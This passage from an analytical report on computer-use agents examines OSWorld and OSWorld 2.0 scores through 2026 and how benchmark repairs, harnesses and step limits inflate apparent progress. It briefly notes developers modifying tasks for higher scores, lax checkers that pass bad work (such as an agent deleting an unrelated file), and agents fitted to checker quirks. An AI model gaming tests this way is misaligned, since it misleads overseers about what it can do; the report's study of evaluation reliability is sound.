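# Forecasting the progress of computer-use agents after one-time gains run out

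## Computer-use agents, their benchmarks and their scores up to December 2026

A computer-use agent is an AI system that completes tasks by operating software. The user types an instruction in ordinary language, such as a request to add last week's receipts to an expense sheet. The agent receives an image of the screen and issues clicks, keystrokes or commands to carry out the task. Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex are commercial examples, and OpenClaw is an open-source one. Part of the appeal of these agents is that nearly all software has buttons and menus, while much of it offers no convenient way for another program to control it.

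Researchers measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic marking. A team from the University of Hong Kong and three partner institutions released the best-known one for computer use, OSWorld, in April 2024, when the strongest agent completed about 12% of the tasks. By August 2026 the top scores were between 86% and 90%. In June 2026 the Hong Kong laboratory released a much harder test, OSWorld 2.0, and the strongest agent finished about a fifth of it. These percentages don't all measure the same thing, so any forecast of further progress depends on knowing what each one measures.

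### From screenshot to click

An agent works in a loop. At each step it receives an observation, which may be a screenshot, an accessibility tree (a structured text description of the windows, buttons and fields on the screen, which screen readers for blind people also use), or both. The agent responds with an action, the computer carries it out, and the agent receives a new observation. *OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) allowed every ordinary use of mouse and keyboard: moving, clicking at given pixel coordinates, dragging, scrolling, typing and key combinations. It also added three special actions, WAIT, DONE and FAIL. The loop ends when the agent issues DONE or FAIL or reaches a step limit, which was 15 in the paper's experiments.

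One of their tasks is to delete all the cookies that Amazon may have saved on the computer. A successful attempt could run like this (the menus differ a little between versions of the Chrome browser):

1. The screenshot shows a Chrome window. The agent clicks the three-dot menu in the corner.
2. The next screenshot shows the open menu, and the agent clicks "Settings".
3. It clicks "Privacy and security", and then, on the page that opens, the entry for stored site data.
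4. A long list of websites appears. The agent clicks the search box and types "amazon".
5. The list shrinks to Amazon's entries. The agent clicks the delete button and, in the next step, confirms.
6. The list is now empty, so the agent issues DONE.

That is nine or ten actions out of 15. Every click requires grounding, which means converting a description such as "the delete button" into the right position on the screen. A miss by a few pixels can open the wrong page. The agent also has to know where Chrome keeps this setting, and it must not stop before the confirmation.

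Xie and colleagues formally describe the arrangement as a partially observable Markov decision process. The computer has a full state, including files and settings that no window displays. Each action changes that state, and the agent observes only part of it. The marking program can also check the parts the agent doesn't observe. In the cookie task, it reads the browser's stored cookies directly and checks that none belongs to amazon.com, regardless of how the agent carried out the task.

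### Three parts of every score

A reported score applies to a particular combination of base model, harness and benchmark. The base model is the general AI model inside the agent, before any computer-use training. The harness is the software around the model that gives it observations, carries out its actions, manages its memory and supplies tools. The benchmark sets the tasks, the marking and the limits.

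OpenAI's model o3 has at least four scores on OSWorld-Verified, depending on the harness and the step limit, and the highest is about six times the lowest. The *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results kept by the web-agent company Yutori, lists o3 on its own at 23.0% with a limit of 100 steps. Inside Agent S2.5, a harness from the company Simular, o3 reached 56.0% under the same limit. With a limit of 15 steps, o3 scored 9.1% on its own and 39.0% inside Agent S2.5.

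The *OSWorld* project page sorts entries by type. A "general model" can use computers among many other things, a "specialized model" has been trained specifically for computer use, and an "agentic framework" uses one or more models in a structured workflow, often with one model planning and another finding where to click.

### How the tests set and mark their tasks

Each OSWorld task runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that testers can reset after every attempt. A configuration file downloads documents, opens programs and arranges windows, so the agent often starts in the middle of somebody's work. In one task, the agent gets a bookkeeping spreadsheet and a folder of receipts, and has to enter the recent transactions. When it stops, the marking script fetches the finished spreadsheet and compares particular cells with a correct copy.

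The set has 369 tasks on Ubuntu, of which 268 use a single application and 101 use several. Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours building it and wrote 134 different evaluation functions. Thirty tasks are deliberately impossible, for instance because they require a feature that no longer exists, and the agent gets the point for these by issuing FAIL. Testers may leave out the eight tasks that depend on Google Drive, so some results cover only 361 tasks. A person needs about two minutes for the median task.

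OSWorld 2.0 has 108 workflows, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours (Yuan and colleagues, *OSWORLD 2.0*, 2026). Strong agents take more than 300 steps per task, against about 30 on the older test. In a typical workflow, an expense claim, the agent must follow a tutorial document, operate an old-fashioned reimbursement website, pick the correct amount out of confusing receipts, check it against email and bank records, and find an employee number in an earlier report. While the agent works, a new email arrives that changes one of the facts. At one point the records contradict each other, and the agent should ask the user, who is simulated by a separate program.

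To make this repeatable, the team hosts its own copies of 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat. The changing environment causes problems for agents that look at the screen, think and then act. In Snorkel AI's report of a talk, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), lead author Mengqi Yuan compares current agents to a person who closes their eyes to think and opens them to act. If a pop-up moves in between, the planned click is wrong.

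The marking differs too. OSWorld comes down to pass or fail, which would give the same zero to an agent that did nothing and to one that slipped at the last step of a two-hour job. OSWorld 2.0 therefore compares the final state of the machine with an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task, weighted by importance and difficulty. Programs do most of the checking, and a language model supplies 11.53% of the total score where a judgement is unavoidable, such as whether an email suits its context. Two figures come out of this:

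- Binary completion is the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes.
- Partial completion is the average share of checkpoint credit earned per task.

An agent that passes 26 of a task's 27 equally weighted checkpoints gets 96% partial credit but a binary score of zero. Partial completion can therefore never be lower than binary completion, and is usually far higher. Claude Opus 4.8, the best agent in the paper, scored 20.6% on binary completion and 54.8% on partial completion. If B is binary completion, P is partial completion and m is the average credit on unfinished tasks, then P = B + (1 − B) × m, so m is about 43% for this agent.

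The agent's successes are also concentrated in certain workflows. If each of 27 checkpoints passed independently with a probability of 54.8%, the agent would complete almost no tasks. Its binary score was 20.6%, so it got some workflows entirely right and others badly wrong. Length is one reason, since Yuan and colleagues found completion close to zero on the longest workflows, even where partial scores stayed high.

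### The record on OSWorld

The table lists the leading results on the older test over time and ends with the best single model's result. From July 2025 on, the figures and dates come from Yutori's copy of the official results.

| Date | Agent | Kind | Step limit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original OSWorld** | | | | |
| April 2024 | Best agent at release | Model in a basic harness | 15 | 12.24% |
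| **OSWorld-Verified** | | | | |
| 28 July 2025 | GTA1 with o3 | Framework | 100 | 53.1% |
| 4 August 2025 | CoAct-1 | Framework | 150 | 60.8% |
| 4 October 2025 | Agent S3 with GPT-5, ten attempts | Framework | 100 | 69.9% |
| 11 December 2025 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, ten attempts | Framework | 100 | 72.6% |
| 20 April 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B | Specialized model | 100 | 80.4% |
| 21 May 2026 | Pointer Agent with Claude Opus 4.7 | Framework | 100 | 83.6% |
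| 25 July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | Framework | 100 | 90.2% |
| 1 August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | General model | 100 | 86.0% |

In the autumn of 2024, between the first two rows, Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the ability to use a computer. The model scored 14.9% from screenshots alone (listed by LLM Stats as *OSWorld Screenshot-only*) and 22.0% in a variant (listed there as *OSWorld Extended*).

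On 28 July 2025, XLANG Lab, the Hong Kong group behind the test, replaced it with a repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, after collecting about 300 reported problems. On the project page, the lab asks developers to compare new runs only with results on the new version. The jump from 22.0% to 53.1% reflects both better agents and a different test, so a straight line through the two scores would not measure the agents' rate of progress.

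The dates are when entries were added to the official results, which can be months after a model's release. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025 but has a July date because the team re-ran older models when the repaired version came out. Most entries also come from a single run. With 361 tasks and a score of 86%, sampling error alone is close to two percentage points, so the 2.6-point gap between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 (83.4%) is weak evidence of a real difference.

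Among general models used without a special framework, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 43.9% in July 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.9% in October, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% in March 2026 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 80.7% in July. Claude Fable 5 later reached 86.0%. The best framework led the best of these models by 17 points in early August 2025 and by about four points a year later. People completed 72.36% of the original tasks.

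Scores on the older test are already close to the maximum, so developers have switched to newer ones. OpenAI's table of computer-use results for GPT-6 Astra, launched in September 2026, included OSWorld 2.0 but not the older test.

### The record on OSWorld 2.0

Headline scores on this test are the easiest to misread because some measure binary completion and others give partial credit. When the test came out on 26 June 2026, the best binary completion score was 20.6%, and the matching partial score was 54.8%. On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), with a score of 72.6%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* labels that figure a partial score, so the comparable gain since June is 17.8 points rather than 52.

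Even that comparison is inexact, because OpenAI used only the tasks that run without internet access, from a revised release of the test dated 8 August, and reported the best result at any level of reasoning effort. On those tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2% and OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7%. GPT-6 Astra scored about two points higher than Claude Opus 5, its closest rival, and took less time per task than GPT-5.6 Sol.

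The results below come from Steel and Snorkel AI. Steel keeps a list of OSWorld 2.0 results with notes on who ran each one and how. Snorkel AI, a data company that helped build the test, publishes its own runs on its *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard. "Batched" means the agent may send several actions at once instead of waiting for a new observation after each.

| Agent | Binary | Partial | Run by, and conditions |
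|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | Benchmark team; batched |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Benchmark team; batched |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI; batched |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI; batched |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta; own harness, August release |
| Simular Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Simular; own harness |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic; August release with modified tasks and grading |
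| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6% | OpenAI; offline tasks, August release |
| Gemini 4 Argon | not given | 69.2% | Google; own harness, batched, offline tasks, best of three runs |

The step limit is 500 throughout, although for GPT-6 Astra that figure comes from Steel, and OpenAI did not mention a limit in its announcement. The limit can greatly affect scores. In the benchmark team's runs, Claude Opus 4.7 with unbatched actions completed 4.6% of tasks within 150 steps and 13.9% within 500, while GPT-5.5 stayed at 13% under both limits.

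The choice of metric can reverse the ranking. Simular's agent scores six points higher than Muse Spark 1.3 on partial completion but almost four points lower on binary completion. Steel ranks by partial score because it separates the agents more clearly, whereas Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, charts binary accuracy. The binary score is the better guide for anyone who wants to hand over a task without checking the result, because a single wrong amount makes an expense claim wrong.

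In the most comparable pair of results, binary completion rose from 20.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 31.4% for Claude Opus 5, both with batched actions, maximum effort and 500 steps. Snorkel AI also lists a second result for Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort, with 44.3% binary and 77.7% partial completion, and does not explain the gap. The two releases of the test may be the cause, but the rows have no release dates. The reported scores for Claude Fable 5.1 also differ, though by less. Steel lists 41.7%, while Yuan put it above 45% in the September talk. A cautious reading is that the best agents went from completing a fifth of the workflows in June to between 31% and 45% by early September. This is fast progress, but more than half of the tasks remain unfinished.

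The newest models add little to this series so far. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google began rolling out to selected users on 30 September according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), scores close to the models already in the series. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which was released on 9 November, are not on Steel's list. On version 1.1 of Agents' Last Exam, another test of long professional tasks, Snorkel AI's site lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 46.9%. OpenAI had earlier reported 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra on a test of that name but did not state the version, so GPT-6.2 Astra's lower score is not evidence of a decline.

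### The forecasting question

Scores on the older test rose 78 points between April 2024 and July 2026, a period in which the models, the test and the way developers ran it all changed. The usual step limit went from 15 to 100, and XLANG Lab repaired the tasks. Developers built harnesses that let agents write code as well as click, and some ran each task ten times and picked one attempt. The models themselves became better at finding buttons, planning and recovering from mistakes, partly because companies spent far more on training them.

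Some of these changes can raise a score only once. Once a faulty marking script has been fixed, it offers no further gain, and an agent that already clicks in the right place can gain little from better aim. But companies can buy more training, stronger base models and more computation per task again next year, though perhaps with smaller returns.

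## How to separate one-time gains from repeatable ones

An agent's score depends on the model, the harness, the version of the test and the run-time budget, meaning the steps, reasoning and attempts that testers allow per task. Measuring the contribution of one of these factors requires changing it while holding the other three fixed. Leaderboards rarely offer such a comparison, and on OSWorld all four changed between 2024 and 2026.

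Some comparisons are cleaner. OpenAI's o3, used on its own, more than doubled its score on OSWorld-Verified under the longer step limit, and that gain came from the extra steps allowed.

The same method can separate gains from different stages of a model's training. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text and then train it further, largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for succeeding at tasks. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, so two models with equal loss differ mainly in what came later. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and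 o3 also had similar losses but scored 127 and 149, and Lorica (2026) credits much of that gap to reinforcement learning in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. But o3 also reasons at length before it answers, so the 22-point gap reflects extra computation at run time as well as extra training.

### Level and slope

A one-time gain raises a score permanently, but the same improvement adds nothing the following year. A repeatable driver contributes to the slope of the trend, because the score keeps rising as long as developers keep increasing that input. Anyone who extends a line through two past scores assumes that all the improvement between them came from repeatable drivers.

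Percentages are a poor scale for comparing gains, because a ten-point gain removes a fifth of an agent's failures at a starting score of 50% but all of them at 90%. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of successes divided by failures, account for this difference. They are 0 at a score of 50%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%.

There is also a statistical reason to use them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by assuming that a score follows an S-shaped curve:

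score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α reflects how widely the difficulty of the tasks varies. Rearranging the formula shows that the log-odds of the score equal α(C − D). If capability grows steadily, the log-odds rise in a straight line, even though the percentage flattens out near the top. A repair that makes the test easier lowers D once. A better harness works roughly like a fixed addition to C.

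A hypothetical agent's score rises from 40% to 80% in a year. Its odds of success go from 2:3 to 4:1, a sixfold increase, and the natural logarithm of six is 1.79. If repairs to the test and work on the harness account for 0.9 of this, better models account for the remaining 0.89.

| What the forecaster extends | Yearly gain in log-odds | Score after one more year | After two more years |
|---|---|---|---|
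| The whole gain | 1.79 | 96.0% | 99.3% |
| The repeatable part | 0.89 | 90.7% | 96.0% |

For the first year, the second forecast implies about nine failures per hundred tasks, more than twice the four implied by the first, though the two forecasts are only five points apart. After two years, it implies almost six times as many failures as the first. For somebody deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised, the ratio of failures matters more than the gap in points.

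The calculation assumes that a perfect agent would score 100%, but faulty tasks can make that impossible. If 5% of the tasks were impossible to pass, the whole-gain forecast for the same agent would drop from 96% to about 93%. Epoch AI found serious errors in about a tenth of OSWorld's tasks, although some of those errors let wrong results pass.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises the more basic objection that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units the way the Celsius scale does. A gain of one in log-odds at the bottom of the scale may be a larger or smaller improvement in ability than the same gain at the top. This weakens any claim about how much more capable an agent has become. The problem matters less for predicting successes and failures on one fixed test, but the straight line is still an assumption that later scores can refute.

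### Jumps that also change the slope

A single invention can produce a one-time gain and also speed up later progress. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are the best-documented case. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves by how well each predicted later results. On three of four measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. The reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

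The three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where programs can easily check the answers. The fourth, based on a coding test with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Computer-use tasks can also have automatic checks, so they could plausibly show a similar change of slope, but these results don't establish it.

Shortly after a trend breaks, a one-time jump and a steeper slope look much the same. In November 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the AI evaluation organisation METR, reported that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. The forum user gw replied in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had probably put two years of accumulated research and unused computing capacity to use within a few months. If so, the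 fast rate should end once the company has worked through the backlog.

Another user, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's models in *dprkay's Shortform*. dprkay thought that METR's assessment had already rebutted a jump alone, but that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fit the data quite well. Results from later models will have to settle such cases, because progress returns to its old rate after a pure jump. OSWorld 2.0 has the same problem with even less data. Claude Opus 5 gained 0.57 in log-odds over Claude Opus 4.8 on binary completion, and one pair of models can't show whether that was a jump or a year's worth of trend progress made in a few months.

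### Why there is no single correct split

Even with perfect measurements, the share of credit that goes to each cause can depend on the order of subtraction. The four o3 scores on OSWorld-Verified show this, since the base model and the test are the same in each:

| | 15 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| o3 on its own | 9.1% (log-odds −2.30) | 23.0% (−1.21) |
| o3 inside Agent S2.5 | 39.0% (−0.45) | 56.0% (0.24) |

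The log-odds rise by 2.54 from the worst combination to the best. The harness adds 1.85 of that (73%) if it comes first, but only 1.45 (57%) if it comes after the longer step limit. Both calculations are correct. Averaging them gives 65%, which game theorists call the Shapley value, but this is only a convention for dividing the credit.

Whether the two causes appear to reinforce each other or partly overlap also depends on the scale used for the four scores. The harness helped more under the long limit in percentage points (33 points against 30), but less in log-odds.

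How much a harness helps also depends on the model. A harness with a planning tool, for example, helps a model that can plan more than one that can't. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that one harness tripled the gap between a stronger and a weaker Claude model on *τ*-bench, a test with simulated customers. But the comparison used only 15 tasks, with one attempt per combination of model and harness, so a few tasks are enough to produce that result. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which pooled several benchmarks, found only a small interaction between model and harness, so the effect may be large in particular pairings and modest on average.

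*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) suggests why the effects of the harness and the model are hard to separate. In its experiments, changing only the harness changed how the same model approached its tasks. The harness limited which routes to a solution were available, and the model determined how well it used them. *MedicalHarness* (2026) addresses this by running every model in every harness several times and measuring the interaction between model and harness separately. However, its summary figure, the "harness share", counts the interaction as part of the harness's effect. Counting it as part of the model's effect would be equally defensible and would give a different share.

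The problem extends to AI progress in general, where combining the published benefits of each method can greatly overstate the total gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) measured how much more computation a small language model needed to reach the same accuracy when individual improvements were removed. Multiplying the separate effects predicted a 21.7-fold gain in efficiency, but the measured gain from all the improvements together was 7.9-fold.

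For a forecast, the order should match the conditions the next agent will face. In the invented example, suppose the test repairs and new harness would have raised last year's model from 40% to 50%, while this year's model would score 62% without them and scores 80% with them. They add 0.9 in log-odds to the new model's score, as before, but would have added only 0.41 to the old model's. Next year's model will run in the new harness on the repaired test, so the forecast should use a year of model progress under those conditions, which is the step from 50% to 80%. Repeating that step gives 94%, compared with 91% from the simple subtraction. The higher figure is right only if the next model benefits from the harness as much as this one did, so a careful forecaster would report both.

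### When one-time gains keep arriving

There is a good argument for including one-time gains in the forecast. Developers may fix a given fault only once, but they find new improvements every year, and a steady supply of them is a trend. Research on algorithmic progress relies on such a trend. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that researchers usually subtract the effect of extra training computation from the growth in capabilities and treat the remainder as algorithmic progress, much as economists estimate productivity growth. Forecasters extend that remainder at a yearly rate, even though each algorithm is invented only once. If the invented agent gains another 0.9 from one-time improvements next year, 96% is the right forecast and 91% is too low.

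The record partly supports this. Ho and colleagues found that a trend line drawn through all past progress in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, probably because reasoning models arrived just then. A forecast based only on known repeatable drivers would leave even less room for a new invention.

But the gains from inventions have been uneven. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from small experiments to the computing budgets of 2023 and attributed 88% of the efficiency gains they could account for, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes. These were the move from an older network design, the LSTM, to the Transformer that today's language models use, and a better balance between model size and training data. Most of the remaining improvements were small.

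The benefit of the Transformer also grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. So some of the progress that looked like a series of inventions came from using more computation with a single old one. A series of ever larger modern models becomes about 63% more efficient each year when measured against an LSTM, but shows no growth in efficiency when measured against an ordinary Transformer. For computer use, this means testing each new improvement on the best current agent, because a harness that would have greatly improved an agent from 2024 may add little to one from 2026.

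Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, modelled what happens to capability if new technologies stop arriving. Their model multiplies together several S-curves, one for each technology, with evenly spaced midpoints. The logarithm of each curve rises at a nearly constant rate well before its midpoint and barely rises well after it, so the growth rate of overall capability is roughly proportional to the number of curves that have not yet passed their midpoints. Growth looks exponential at first, slows as each technology matures, and ends after the last one has matured.

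Fitting this model to METR's time horizons (the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes half the time) put the midpoint of the base-model curve in November 2024 and that of the reasoning curve in June 2026. The fitted curves implied a slowdown, but evidence since then points to faster progress. OpenAI's pretraining loss, which concerns base models alone, began falling faster in 2026. In November, AP (2026) reported an independent finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check that conclusion. Still, no slowdown is visible, so either new curves have started or the old ones had more growth left than the fit estimated.

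That evidence is about AI in general, and a fixed test offers fewer one-time gains. Suppose misplaced clicks cause a quarter of the failures of the invented agent, which now scores 80%. Perfect clicking could raise its score to 85% at most, a gain of 0.35 in log-odds. The number of wrongly marked tasks similarly limits the gain from repairing them. Harness work has no such obvious limit, because developers can keep adding tools and improving memory management, so it is the most likely to keep producing one-time gains.

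Whether that stream counts as slope depends on whether new gains keep arriving and how large they are on current agents. In the example, if repairs stopped and new harness work added 0.3 next year, the simple forecast would rise from 91% to about 93%.

If each gain takes more researchers or computation than the previous gain of the same size, the stream of gains will continue only while budgets grow. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks that some of the recent acceleration came from progress getting easier, for example through reinforcement learning, in which case further gains would take fewer resources for a while. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considers the less favourable possibility that some recent progress came from an unusually large increase in training computation. Anthropic's Mythos model cost about five times as much to use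 as its predecessor, which suggests that it was about five times larger. Such a large increase in training computation brings later progress forward, and Anthropic would need another increase of that size to repeat the jump.

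## Repairs to benchmarks and errors in scoring

Fixing a benchmark's marking script can raise or lower an agent's score even when the agent hasn't changed. The score rises when the fix gives credit for correct work that was marked wrong, and falls when it removes credit for incorrect work that was marked right. The recorded score is the share of tasks the agent completed correctly, minus the share it completed correctly but was marked wrong on, plus the share it failed but was marked right on.

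### The repair of July 2025

OSWorld's makers overhauled it 15 months after its release. According to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), about ten people spent roughly two months on some 300 reported problems. The table gives an example of each main type of problem.

| Problem | Example | How the team handled such cases |
|---|---|---|
| Changed website | speedtest.net removed the CSV export that a task relied on | Check the page's address instead of its layout, where possible |
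| Blocked access | Budget.com, a car-rental site, began showing CAPTCHAs | Use proxy servers, or switch to a similar site |
| Ambiguous instruction | "Fill all blank cells" gave no range | Clarify the wording, or accept several answers |
| Over-strict checker | In a task to double-space two paragraphs, the empty line between them could decide the result | Accept both versions |
| Fragile set-up | A script moved the cursor before the word processor had finished loading | Wait for the program to load |
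| Wrongly "impossible" task | An extension could change the background in the VS Code editor, though the team had marked this as impossible | Accept the workaround, or rule it out in the instruction |

With the last type, an agent that gave up got the point, while one that found the extension failed. Most of the other repairs made the test easier, and some document checks began to award partial credit instead of zero.

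Many of the reports came from companies that build agents, including OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and Moonshot AI. A developer has much more reason to report a script that rejects its agent's correct work than one that accepts its agent's mistakes. The repairs may therefore have raised scores more than an impartial review would have.

XLANG Lab mainly changed the scoring scripts and kept the instructions unchanged where it could, so that old and new scores would stay roughly comparable. But Epoch AI found that the July update changed most of the instructions, and that XLANG Lab had edited about another 10% by the time Epoch reviewed the benchmark. Two scores labelled "OSWorld-Verified" may therefore come from slightly different tests.

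### The same agents before and after

Nobody appears to have published a test of the same agent on the old and new tasks with everything else fixed. The closest substitute is *GTA1* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which lists scores on both versions for several agents. *OpenCUA* (2025) reports the second score for UI-TARS-72B-DPO, a ByteDance model.

| Agent | Step limit | Original test | Repaired test | Change in points |
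|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B with o3 | 100 | 45.2% | 53.1% | +7.9 |
| Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 41.4% | 45.8% | +4.4 |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 50 | 24.6% | 25.8% | +1.2 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100 | 26.9% | 27.4% | +0.5 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 100 | 42.5% | 41.8% | −0.7 |

The average gain is 2.7 points. Chance alone could produce most of these differences, since the sampling error on the gap between two such scores can reach 3.7 points. The lab moved the test from local machines to Amazon's cloud at the same time, and it had noticed that results varied with machine speed.

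The UI-TARS models' scores hardly changed, perhaps because their developer had already patched the broken tasks before XLANG Lab did. The lab complains that developers had been running their own versions of the test, and that some had modified tasks to get higher scores.

OpenAI's computer-use agent is an extreme case, scoring 38.1% on the original test with 200 steps and 31.4% on the repaired test with 100. The lower step limit probably explains little of the drop, because going from 50 to 100 steps on the repaired test added only 0.1 points. Differences in how the two teams ran the agent may matter more.

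*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section, and put the resulting loss for a UI-TARS agent at 28 percentage points in that section. Since 13 is 28% of 46, this implies that the agent would otherwise have passed every broken task. That is unlikely for an agent that failed more than half of the whole test, so the figure is better read as an upper limit. Spread over all 369 OSWorld tasks, it comes to 3.5 points.

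Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 22.0% in late 2024, and GTA1 scored 53.1% in July 2025, an increase of 31 points. Even if the repair caused all of GTA1's 7.9-point gain, that gain would be only a quarter of the increase.

Better-controlled comparisons on other benchmarks show that repairs can have much larger effects. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) reran one agent in the same set-up on a test of building data pipelines, before and after correcting the marking script and removing unreliable reference answers. Its score rose from 22.66% to 32.51%. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) held the agents' behaviour fixed by replaying 4,320 saved runs under corrected marking, and overall success fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The correction also changed which agent ranked first.

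A single repair can raise scores on some tasks and lower them on others. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compares pass rates on two versions of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The pass rate on one programming task rose from 5% to 80%. On another it fell from 53.3% to 36.7%, because a broken set-up had left the old checker with nothing to compare against, so it had accepted wrong answers.

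### What the repair left behind

Epoch AI found serious errors in about a tenth of the tasks in the repaired version of OSWorld. One of the two reviewers inspected every task, and the other checked a random sample. Some errors cause correct work to be marked as a failure. In one task the user wants a rental car from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the checker also requires a time of noon, which the instruction never mentions. Other errors let poor work pass. When a user asks the agent to "zoom out a little bit" on a spreadsheet, the checker accepts any smaller zoom level, even an unreadable 10%.

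If all of these tasks were impossible to pass, no agent could score much above 90%. The best agent scores 90.2%, about at that limit. Perhaps many of the errors make the checkers accept incorrect work, the lab has fixed more tasks since the review, or developers have fitted their agents to the checkers' quirks.

About 10% of the tasks also depend on live websites. The checker for one TripAdvisor hotel search looks for elements at exact positions in the page's code, so a redesign would make the task unsolvable. The lab may have to repair such tasks again every year, and each round of repairs only restores points lost since the last one. A forecaster who treated every round as new progress would count the same points repeatedly.

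### How many failures are really failures?

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 public runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Of these, 57 came from OSWorld-Verified and the rest from four web-use benchmarks. Two language models judged every run from its screenshots and logs. Two groups of people then re-judged 104 of the runs, including all those on which the models disagreed.

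They concluded that 23 of the 150 verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 of these cases the agent had done the task, and in the other seven the task was broken. On OSWorld-Verified, 10 of 57 verdicts (17.5%) were wrong. One of its tasks concerned the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

These rates are rough. The OSWorld-Verified rate is based on only 57 runs, so the true figure could plausibly lie between 10% and 29%. The judges also differed. On the 104 shared runs, one language model marked 7.7% of the verdicts as wrong, while one group of people marked 20.2% as wrong.

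If a share w of recorded failures is wrong and the recorded score is S, the errors hide w × (1 − S) of the score:

| Recorded score | Points hidden at the overall rate (15.3%) | Points hidden at the OSWorld-Verified rate (17.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.3 | 14.0 |
| 50% | 7.7 | 8.8 |
| 80% | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| 90% | 1.5 | 1.8 |

By this estimate, the scoring errors exaggerate progress. An agent whose recorded score rose from 20% to 80% would really have improved from about 32% to 83%, a gain of 51 points instead of 60.

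The table assumes that the same share of recorded failures is wrong at every score. This is doubtful because a checker can only reject correct work if the agent produces some, so weak agents should have fewer correct solutions rejected. If the checkers for a fixed 10% of tasks rejected every correct solution, an agent that truly completes 25% of the tasks would lose 2.5 points, and one that completes 95% would lose 9.5. The errors would remove more points as agents improve, so recorded scores would understate progress. Real checkers fall somewhere between these two assumptions, because many reject some correct solutions and accept others. Auditing the failures of a weak and a strong agent on the same tasks would help show which assumption is closer.

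Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so their audit doesn't estimate how often agents pass when they shouldn't. This matters most near the top of the scale. At a score of 90% there are nine passes for every failure, and if 1.7% of the passes were wrong, they would offset all the points lost to wrong failures. Zhu and colleagues point out that OSWorld's checkers inspect only the parts of the computer relevant to the task. An agent could fix a spreadsheet, delete an unrelated file and still pass.

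### Memorised tasks and tuning to the test

An agent can also gain points by knowing the test. OSWorld's tasks, marking scripts and reference files are all public, and each task always starts from the same state.

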